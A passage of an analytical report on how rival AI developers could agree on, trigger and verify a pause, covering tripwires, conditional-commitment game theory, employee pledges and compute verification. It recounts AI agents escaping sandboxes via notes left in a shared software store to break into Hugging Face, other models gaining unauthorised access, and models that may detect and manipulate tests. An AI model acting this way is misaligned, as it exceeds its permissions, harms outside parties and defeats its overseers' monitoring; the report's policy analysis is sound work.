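| Trigger | Who sees it first | What rivals could dispute | How a developer could cheat |
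|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | The developer or its auditor | Whether the test is sound and the threshold is right | Test weakly, or not at all |
| Incident | Often the victim | How serious it was and whose model caused it | Hide incidents that harm no outsider |
| Measured rate of progress | The developer | The measure, the baseline and the cause | Choose a flattering measure, or leave out unreleased models |
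| Fixed date | Everyone | Almost nothing | Rush work through beforehand |
| Fixed amount of compute | Whoever runs the data centre | What counts as one training run | Split a run up, or hide some of it |

The triggers that are easiest to see tend to be the least related to danger. A date, for example, is impossible to fake but does not depend on what the models can do. A compute limit is more relevant, and outsiders can at least count chips and data centres. However, the same limit allows more capable models over time, because developers find ways to get more from the same chips. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the limit can achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start.

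Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they stop being useful over time. OpenAI's new model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI worried the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI could do this on its own, but rivals bound by a common test would first have had to agree on the new one.

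### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how an incident can trigger a pause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were working in sealed virtual computers that could install programs from a shared software store. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note for others in the store. On 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the next alarm did not realise how much it mattered.

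That alarm came on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team blocked one loophole, rebuilt the store and let security tests resume. By 8 July agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked the two events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

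On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a partial halt. The company had immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them restart case by case. For two weeks, for which the statement gives no dates, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. This halt was narrower than the one a spokesperson described to Fortune (2026), who said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

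By then a second trigger had overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It confirmed this on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its judgement may have been right, but its rivals had no independent assessment to act on.

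No rival is known to have stopped in response. Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, and Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Yet Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which the office of the American congressman Ted Lieu posted. A common rule about incidents might therefore have stopped at least three developers that summer, but without one, each developer decided how serious its own case was.

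An incident that harms an outsider is harder to hide, because the victim has good reason to report it. The warning signs of May and June harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so only OpenAI could have reported them. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and was "not alone in this" (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

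### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause its work if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive argued that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

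The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if it were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause. The normal rate is the fastest extended progress, over at least three generations of models, that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

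On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a safety document published the day before, it had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

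METR had made its own estimate five days before the filing, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On one capability index, the speed-up was about 1.7 times without the latest internal models and about 1.9 times with them, so a rival that could test only Anthropic's public models would have seen a smaller change.

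Rivals could not check the rest of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, reasoning that it could help other developers speed up. The worry is reasonable, but it creates a problem for a shared tripwire, because the developers that would have to stop are the ones Anthropic least wants to show the evidence to.

When Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy commits it to ambitious security research, thorough logging and analysis of its internal AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. These measures do not include stopping. Anthropic completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, on 6 October (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*), before it declared the threshold met.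 In early December Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current. The six-week training delay that Amodei confirmed on 30 November was therefore Anthropic's choice rather than a requirement of these measures.

Whether the threshold appeared to have been crossed also depended heavily on who was measuring. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report called a true figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February assessment, which relied partly on a staff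 survey that METR (2026) considered too small and too coarse to show much about the risk.

A rate of progress is a slow trigger too, since nobody can measure it until some of the progress has happened. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that by the time the overall rate has doubled, AI might already be speeding up the researchers themselves about tenfold, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's "or expect" clause lets the company act before the rate can be measured, but outsiders can check an expectation even less easily than a measurement.

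### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Setting a tripwire is easier than knowing where the real danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how people cooperate without that knowledge. Their paper *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) is about climate change, but the problem has a similar structure.

In one experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players could first announce nonbinding targets and pledges.

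Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, which they could reach if each player gave 15. A player who then held back one €1 chip would save €0.95 and lose €15, so players had no reason to cheat as long as the others gave their 15. These groups usually reached the threshold.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the player who gave the chip, far less than the €0.95 it cost. Counting the payments from the pool, the chip was worth €2 to the group, so all ten players would have done best by giving everything. But cooperation collapsed, and the groups usually failed to avoid the loss. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, they cooperated about as well as groups that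 knew both.

Players do not need to know exactly where the threshold is. By the same arithmetic, a player gains by giving the last €1 chip when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips (€15 divided by €0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

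For AI developers, this suggests that arguing over how bad a catastrophe would be may do less harm than not knowing which model would cause it. It also explains the appeal of a tripwire, which replaces the unknown line with one that developers have agreed on. But crossing an agreed line carries no automatic penalty like the €15 that everyone in the laboratory lost when the group missed the threshold. Developers would have to attach a consequence, such as the end of the agreement. The students were also playing for small sums, and none of them thought that winning would change the world.

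### False alarms and missed alarms

If any developer's failed test stops everyone, false alarms add up quickly. Suppose that seven developers each test two safe models a year, and that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding danger. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is then 51%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the first would reduce that chance to about 3%, but it would also miss more dangerous models. If each test misses 20% of them, requiring two failures would raise the share missed to 36%.

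Needless pauses are expensive, and they make developers less likely to act on the next alarm. Keeping the first response short can limit the damage. OpenAI now does something similar internally. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Rivals could adopt a slower version, in which one failed test would start a brief pause and a second test, run by somebody else, would determine whether the pause continued. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wanted to resume development.

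Missed alarms are harder to deal with, because a developer will not find dangers it does not look for. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company believes its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. That system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it monitors, and a developer under pressure from rivals will be tempted to save that money. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may also increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

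A shared auditor would help, but developers would still control much of what it saw. Whistleblowers could report tests that a developer skipped or results that it hid. To discourage a laggard from raising a false alarm, the agreement could require any developer that raises an alarm to stop first, hand the model over for independent testing and stay stopped until the auditor has finished. This rule would also give an honest developer one more reason not to raise a real alarm.

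## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Agreeing on a tripwire gives no developer a reason to believe that its rivals will stop once the tripwire is crossed. The natural remedy is for each developer to promise to stop if its rivals do. This protects a developer from stopping alone if its rivals refuse to join, but not if they join and then cheat.

How much a conditional commitment helps depends on which of the two games described earlier the developers are in. In the stag hunt, a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0. If it offers to pause only when its rival makes the same offer, it gets 6 if the rival agrees and 2 if the rival refuses, so it loses nothing by offering. Once both have agreed, neither wants to cheat, because a developer that continues while its rival pauses gets 4 instead of 6.

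In the prisoner's dilemma, offering to pause if the rival does is risky because the rival can agree and then continue. The developer making the offer gets 6 if both pause and 5 if the rival refuses, but if the rival breaks its word, the rival gets 7 and the developer gets 3. A conditional promise can therefore be enough for developers who fear the danger enough to be in a stag hunt and who know this about each other. Other developers also need a way to enforce the promise.

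### Assurance contracts

Economists first studied such promises as a way to fund public goods like flood walls, which protect people whether or not they helped to pay. In an assurance contract, each person pledges money on the condition that enough others do. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, and backers keep their money if a project misses its target.

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a version of this in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). In their game, people give any amount towards a project, which goes ahead if the gifts cover its cost. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. Suppose three neighbours each value a street lamp at 50 and the lamp costs 90. If each gives 30, nobody gains by giving less, because they would lose a lamp worth 50 to save at most 30. But if nobody gives anything, nobody gains by giving either, because a single neighbour would have to pay 90 for a lamp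 worth 50 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman set aside strategies that are never better than some alternative, and equilibria that a small chance of mistakes would upset. In the remaining equilibria, people fund the project if it is worth more to the group than it costs. This result assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, but rival AI developers don't know what a pause is worth to each other.

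Alexander Tabarrok's "dominant" assurance contract (1998) gives people a reason to sign even if they expect it to fail. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few people sign. Suppose ten people each value a project at 100, the price is 80 each, all ten must sign, and the bonus is 5. Someone who signs gains 20 if the other nine sign and 5 if they don't. Someone who refuses gets nothing in either case. Signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy, so all ten sign and the organiser never pays the bonus.

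This works so well only if everyone must sign for the contract to take effect. If eight signatures were enough and eight others had already signed, a ninth person would gain 100 by refusing and only 20 by signing.

A government or foundation could offer AI developers a similar bonus if they sign a pause agreement and too few others join. Quartz reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so any plausible bonus would be tiny compared with what is at stake. A small bonus may still be enough, because it only has to outweigh the drawbacks of signing, such as legal fees and awkward questions from shareholders. However, a developer that was sure a rival would refuse could sign just to collect the money.

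Both contracts solve the problem of too few people joining, but both rely on someone else for enforcement. Bagnoli and Lipman's contract needs a collector who holds the money in advance and honestly returns it if too few people join. Tabarrok's needs courts that will make signatories pay and an organiser who can afford the bonuses. A pause is harder to secure because nobody can collect it in advance, and a developer that has kept its promise for five months can still break it in the sixth.

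### Promises that refer to each other

Conditional promises can also fail when combined. If two developers each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their word whether both pause or both continue. Other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50.

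Their solution makes each promise depend on the other side's promise, not on what the other side ends up doing. They illustrate it with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and lawyers know one another's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer.

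If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. With the payoffs used for AI developers above, each gets 6. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer would hope for 7, but the other's flexible lawyer would respond aggressively, and both would get 5. The spouses cooperate even though they play the game only once and can't punish each other in later rounds.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any game between two players with finitely many options, a suitable set of conditional commitments can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. Each player remains free to play without making a commitment. The technique extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate the punishment.

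The result is less encouraging than it sounds, for two reasons. The first is that it can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, both sides choosing tough lawyers is also an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing among the outcomes to choosing from a large stack of contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale happens only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think ordinary talk beforehand would usually be enough to agree on a contract. AI developers would at least need someone to circulate a single text.

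The theorem by Kalai and colleagues assumes that each side can see the other's commitment and that the commitment then determines what its owner does, so neither side can back out halfway through. They describe their commitment devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open whether an outside body would supply the devices or the players could make their own. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether commitments that the other side cannot observe would change anything.

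In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), which Kalai and colleagues discuss, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. This removes the gap between promise and action most completely, because the programs make the moves and no court is needed. For example, a developer could submit a program that pauses if the other program is identical to it and continues otherwise. If both developers submit this program, both pause, but a developer that submits anything else faces a rival that continues.

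Unlike a program, though, a company's board can publish its promise without revealing how it will act. The nearest equivalent would be software that both sides could inspect and neither could bypass, and that controlled whether each developer's data centres could train models. Somebody would still have to make sure that no developer had data centres the software did not control.

Kalai and colleagues also show how rivals can share something indivisible without a third party to decide who gets it. Suppose two developers have agreed to end a pause, but the auditor can clear only one at a time. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first developer goes first, and if they differ, the second does. A developer that picks its number at random guarantees itself an even chance of going first, whatever the other picks. In one of the paper's games, a joint lottery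 like this is worth 5 to each player, while the best equal outcome from Tennenholtz's programs is worth 3⅛. The programs do worse because they randomize independently, so sometimes both players give way and sometimes neither does.

Developers can make conditional commitments about sharing information as well as about how they act. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends these results to players with private information, and gives examples in which they reach an efficient outcome only if they can conditionally reveal what they know. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress. In principle, it might release that evidence to a rival that had bound itself to release its own.

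### How many have to join

The simplest conditional promise for a large group is to contribute if at least a certain number of people do. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a mechanism in which each person chooses a number k and sends the message "I am willing to contribute if at least k people contribute in total."

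Suppose five people can each contribute 10, and each contribution is worth 4 to every one of the five. A lone contributor loses 6 and two contributors lose 2 each, but three contributors gain 2 each. Someone who commits to contribute only if at least three people do, counting themselves, therefore cannot lose by contributing. If all five make this commitment, all five contribute and each gains 10.

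But a low number encourages free riding. If one of the five withdrew, the other four would still contribute because their condition would still be met, and the one who withdrew would gain 16 instead of 10. If the other four had named 5, withdrawing would have cancelled every contribution and left that person with nothing. The higher number gives everyone a reason to contribute, but it also lets any one person stop the project.

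Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people choose risk-free messages like these and keep adjusting them in ways that benefit them, the process can settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They tested this in two laboratory environments, one where participants all valued the public good equally and knew it, and another where their valuations differed and they had incomplete information. Every stable outcome in both environments matched the prediction. Participants also contributed significantly more often than those in comparison groups, who just chose whether to contribute. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) had earlier set up a similar comparison, in which participants could make their contribution depend on the total that everybody gave.

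These experiments support the idea that people will use conditional offers sensibly. They provide little evidence about cheating, because the mechanism automatically turns messages into contributions. A participant could not announce a contribution, wait for the others to pay and then keep the money.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause. Suppose that each of five developers will pause if the total number pausing, itself included, reaches its own threshold. A and B need three, C and D need four, and E needs all five. To find the largest group in which every member's threshold is met, start with everyone who is willing to sign, remove any developer that needs more participants than the group has, and repeat until no one else has to be removed.

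| Who refuses | Who drops out as a result | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | All five |
| A, who needs three | E, then C and D, then B | Nobody |
| C, who needs four | E, then D, then A and B | Nobody |
| E, who needs five | Nobody | A, B, C and D |

The most reluctant developer is the only one the others can pause without. A and B are the keenest on a pause, but if either refuses, no group of the remaining developers would meet all its members' conditions for pausing. Organisers who spend all their effort on the most reluctant developer could therefore be making a mistake. It may be more useful to persuade C to accept a pause by three developers, because A, B and C could then pause even if both D and E refused.

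E is also the developer most likely to leave later. Once all five have paused, each of the other four knows that its departure would end the pause, but if E resumed work, the rest would still have the four they need. They could prevent this by raising the number they require to five, but then the pause would fail if any one developer refused to sign or later left. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of signing, a pause that needs A, B, C and D starts 66% of the time, and one that needs all five starts 59% of the time.

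There is always exactly one largest pause. If two different groups would each satisfy their members, the combined group would be at least as big as either and would satisfy all their members. Whoever counts the promises therefore needs no power to choose between groups, and the developers could all check the result themselves.

Real developers would care about who joins as well as how many. A leader might not count a distant follower as one of the three it requires, and an American developer might insist that at least one Chinese developer join. The method still works with such conditions, as long as adding a member never makes an existing member less willing to take part.

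### What developers have promised

No frontier developer has published a promise that specifies a number, a list of names and a date. The closest promises are less specific, and the developer that made each one would decide whether its condition had been met.

OpenAI made the oldest of these commitments in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

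In its charter, OpenAI promises to join the leader rather than to pause, but the promise addresses a problem that a pause has too. A developer in second place has little to lose by taking risks, and a share in the leader's project would give it a reason to stop. The promise is weak because OpenAI would first have to conclude that a rival was careful enough, shared its values and was about to win, and companies seldom think all of this about their competitors. The charter names no one else who could make that judgement, and no consequence if OpenAI went on competing.

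*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026), which sets out what guides OpenAI's work, does not repeat the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could describe a joint pause, but he does not say what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to waiting for anyone in particular.

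The Davos remarks of January 2026 are also less of a joint offer than they may seem. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked about a pause that every company and country joined. His participation threshold was thus everyone, so a single holdout would release him. He had declined to sign the 2023 open letter for a similar reason, since he saw no use in a halt by the signatories alone.

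Amodei was speaking on a different panel, where he and Hassabis discussed a slower pace of development. One of them said "I would prefer that" about AI taking longer to arrive. Transformer attributes the words to Amodei, while the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes them to Hassabis. Amodei doubted that an agreement with "geopolitical adversaries" could be enforced. He said that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, the remaining issue would be "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out. He therefore seems to think that two companies could agree on a slowdown without a central authority, provided that nobody else could catch up. Neither man said what the other would be entitled to do if the agreement broke down.

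Anthropic went further in June. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Favaro write that Anthropic would expect to slow down, or to pause for a time, provided that its leading rivals verifiably did the same. This is the most explicit statement of its kind by a frontier developer, but it falls short of a commitment in several ways:

- "We expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, and a company that fails to do what it expected has not broken a promise.
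- It applies only once systems exist that let developers verify each other's pauses. Until somebody builds them, Anthropic owes nothing.
- The rivals that must stop are those "at or near the frontier", which has no agreed boundary. Anthropic could continue because one developer a few months behind had not stopped, or pause without it.

Clark and Favaro write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The choice of adjudicator matters most for a conditional promise, because a developer that judges its own condition can always find that a rival has not quite met it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that, when they wrote, there were no agreed thresholds, no body had the standing to call a pause, and no competitor had accepted the idea.

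Chan and O'Brien report that OpenAI had argued, the day before Anthropic's post, that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI development. Even if OpenAI had replied "we would pause if Anthropic did", the two companies would have been like the players who each promise to match the other. Both could have continued indefinitely without breaking a promise.

The repair that Kalai and colleagues suggest would be fairly simple to write. Each developer would sign the same text, promising to stop specified work on a fixed date if certain named developers, or a certain number of them, had signed by an earlier date. Anyone could then check whether the condition had been met by counting signatures. A common date would also remove the advantage of stopping second, which Fudenberg and Koh identify as a reason for each firm to wait for the other. The signatures would prove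 only that everyone had promised, so developers would still need a way to check whether the others had stopped, and a response if they had not.

### Clauses that loosen restraint

Some company policies contain the opposite kind of condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the rival's. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and the framework sets no penalty for getting them wrong. The company was rewriting the framework in 2026.

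Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

Such clauses are not necessarily in bad faith, since a conditional pause contains one too. "I will stop if you stop" also means "I will continue if you continue", and the flexible lawyer in the divorce example deters aggression by being ready to return it. A developer with no exception has promised to pause even if it does so alone, which is its worst outcome in the stag hunt. The two kinds of clause differ mainly in where they start. Under a conditional pause, everyone races until enough developers have signed, while under an exception, everyone is careful until somebody stops being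 careful. The exception is safer if developers are slow to act, but a single careless rival can trigger it.

Requiring a developer to keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's slows the decline but does not stop it. If three developers have safeguards worth 10, 8 and 5 on some scale, and each may drop to one point above the developer below it, the second can fall from 8 to 6, which allows the first to fall from 10 to 7. Both would then have weaker safeguards because of the least careful developer, even though it changed nothing.

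Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, which went further than adding an exception. According to a Bloomberg report described by Quartz, the company framed the decision as a response to a regulatory climate that put national competitiveness above precaution. Four months later, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if others did, which made a pause depend on its rivals' actions rather than its own safeguards.

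The change also shows that a developer can rewrite a promise it made to itself rather than break it, as Anthropic did with its 2023 policy. Critics could object, but rivals had given nothing in exchange for the promise, so they had no grounds to demand anything back. A pause agreement that let each member amend its own terms would have the same flaw. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July does not restore the promise.

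### A pledge by employees

Researchers, like companies, could make conditional promises. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, describes a statement for the researchers who build the models to sign. Each would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed the same statement. The proposal does not specify K or N. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

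The process would begin with a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. If enough were interested, a secure website would then collect signatures under real names and verify where each person worked. The names would stay confidential unless the threshold was reached. Until then, the site would publish only a count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised, so that people could see how close the walkout was and prepare for it. Anyone could withdraw, and people who changed jobs would be expected to do so.

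The researchers' pledge to walk away is a better-designed conditional commitment than anything the companies have offered. It takes effect only when enough people have signed, so two groups of researchers cannot wait for each other forever. Signatures are kept secret to protect the people who signed if the pledge fails. Walking away could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

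The threshold is hard to meet, however, because every lab has to reach it separately, and extra signatures at one lab can't make up for a shortfall at another. If each of the seven had an 80% chance of finding N signatories, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing their jobs, and the proposal raises the question of whether a version without them would be worthwhile. Many researchers in the United States are on work visas, and those on an H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed.

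Whoever ran the website would decide whether the condition had been met, and would need everyone's trust. According to the proposal, any way of verifying a work email address would carry some risk of exposure. People who signed but kept working would face only embarrassment when their names came out. A lab could benefit if its own staff signed and kept working while researchers elsewhere walked out.

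The joint statement by employees in July shows that many of them are worried. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", Axios reports. But the signatories asked the government to act and committed themselves to nothing, so the statement is little evidence of how many would give up their pay.

A walkout might also slow development less than its organisers hope. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The reader also estimated that the labs outside the leading group were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would require xAI's staff to join the walkout. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but conceded that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect.

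## How rivals can check one another

A developer that has stopped needs to know whether each rival's declared data centres are doing forbidden work, and whether the rival has enough undeclared machines to matter. Speed matters as well as accuracy, because cheating can be worthwhile if it takes a long time to detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks for declared machines and two for undeclared work. For declared machines, inspectors must confirm that the models and outputs came from the work the developer describes, and that this work obeys the rules, for example by staying below a size limit. For undeclared work, they must account for all the running time of known data centres and satisfy themselves that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

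The study covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which includes training a frontier model but not small experiments. If a pause also banned research into better training methods, rivals could check only part of the ban by watching chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so rivals would not have to depend on any one of them. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, a violation would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. Two devices from the same untrusted supplier might not be independent,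 because they could fail together.

The table below adds inspections and embedded evaluators to the six layers. The reporting times are rough estimates.

| Method | What it measures | Who sees the data | How soon it could report | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Number and location of chips | Inspectors | At each visit, or continuously with cameras | Sites and total capacity | Usable now, given access |
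| Power and other sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Whether the declared work matches the chips' activity | Inspectors, or a data centre both sides trust | Minutes for sensors, longer for re-runs | Code and data, during re-runs | Early trials |
| Network recorders | Traffic between chips, or in and out of a data centre | A device both sides have examined | Minutes to days | Models and data, if the device leaks | Early methods |
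| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Software both sides accept | Almost at once | Almost everything, if the security fails | Some features common, but not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | A confidential office or interviewers | When somebody talks | Whatever staff reveal | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can find | One government | Unpredictable | The target's secrets, and the agencies' sources | Usable now, but hard for others to check |
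| Embedded evaluators | Models, documents and working practices | The evaluators, then the public after redactions | As soon as the contract lets them report | Most of a developer's secrets | In place at Anthropic, on trial at OpenAI |

### Counting chips

Inspectors could begin with the least technical method, which is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor.

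*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The most demanding version would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The experts who described it judged it not yet feasible. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites by combining accounts of declared material with inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

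Rivals could also check the location of each other's chips remotely. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers together could narrow the chip's location to a general area without anyone entering the building. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip to prove that the reply came from that chip, but today's chips probably do not protect such keys well enough.

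Rivals who count each other's chips must also agree on which chips to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. For a pause, these may be the harder problems, because a developer's data centres may be in several countries and belong to other companies.

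### Checking what the chips are doing

Developers would still serve their existing models to customers during a pause, so their chips would keep running. Inspectors would therefore need compute accounting, in which each data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors confirm as many entries as they can. They would then assess whether the chip time they could not confirm was enough to violate the pause.

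Suppose a developer declares 20,000 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden training run needs 10 million. If inspectors can confirm 96% of the hours, 576,000 a month remain unconfirmed. These add up to 6.9 million over a year, which is too few for the run, but 13.8 million over two years, which is enough. Confirming 96% is therefore sufficient for a one-year pause, but not for a two-year pause or for a one-year pause by a developer with twice as many chips.

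Inspectors can confirm an entry by re-running part of the declared work and comparing the results, and they need to check only a sample of entries. If 5% of the entries are false, and a re-run always exposes a false entry, a random sample of 100 has a less than 1% chance of missing them all. If only 1% are false, that chance rises to 37%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 entries to reduce it to 5%. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak code or data, which Scher and Thiergart consider "a tall order".

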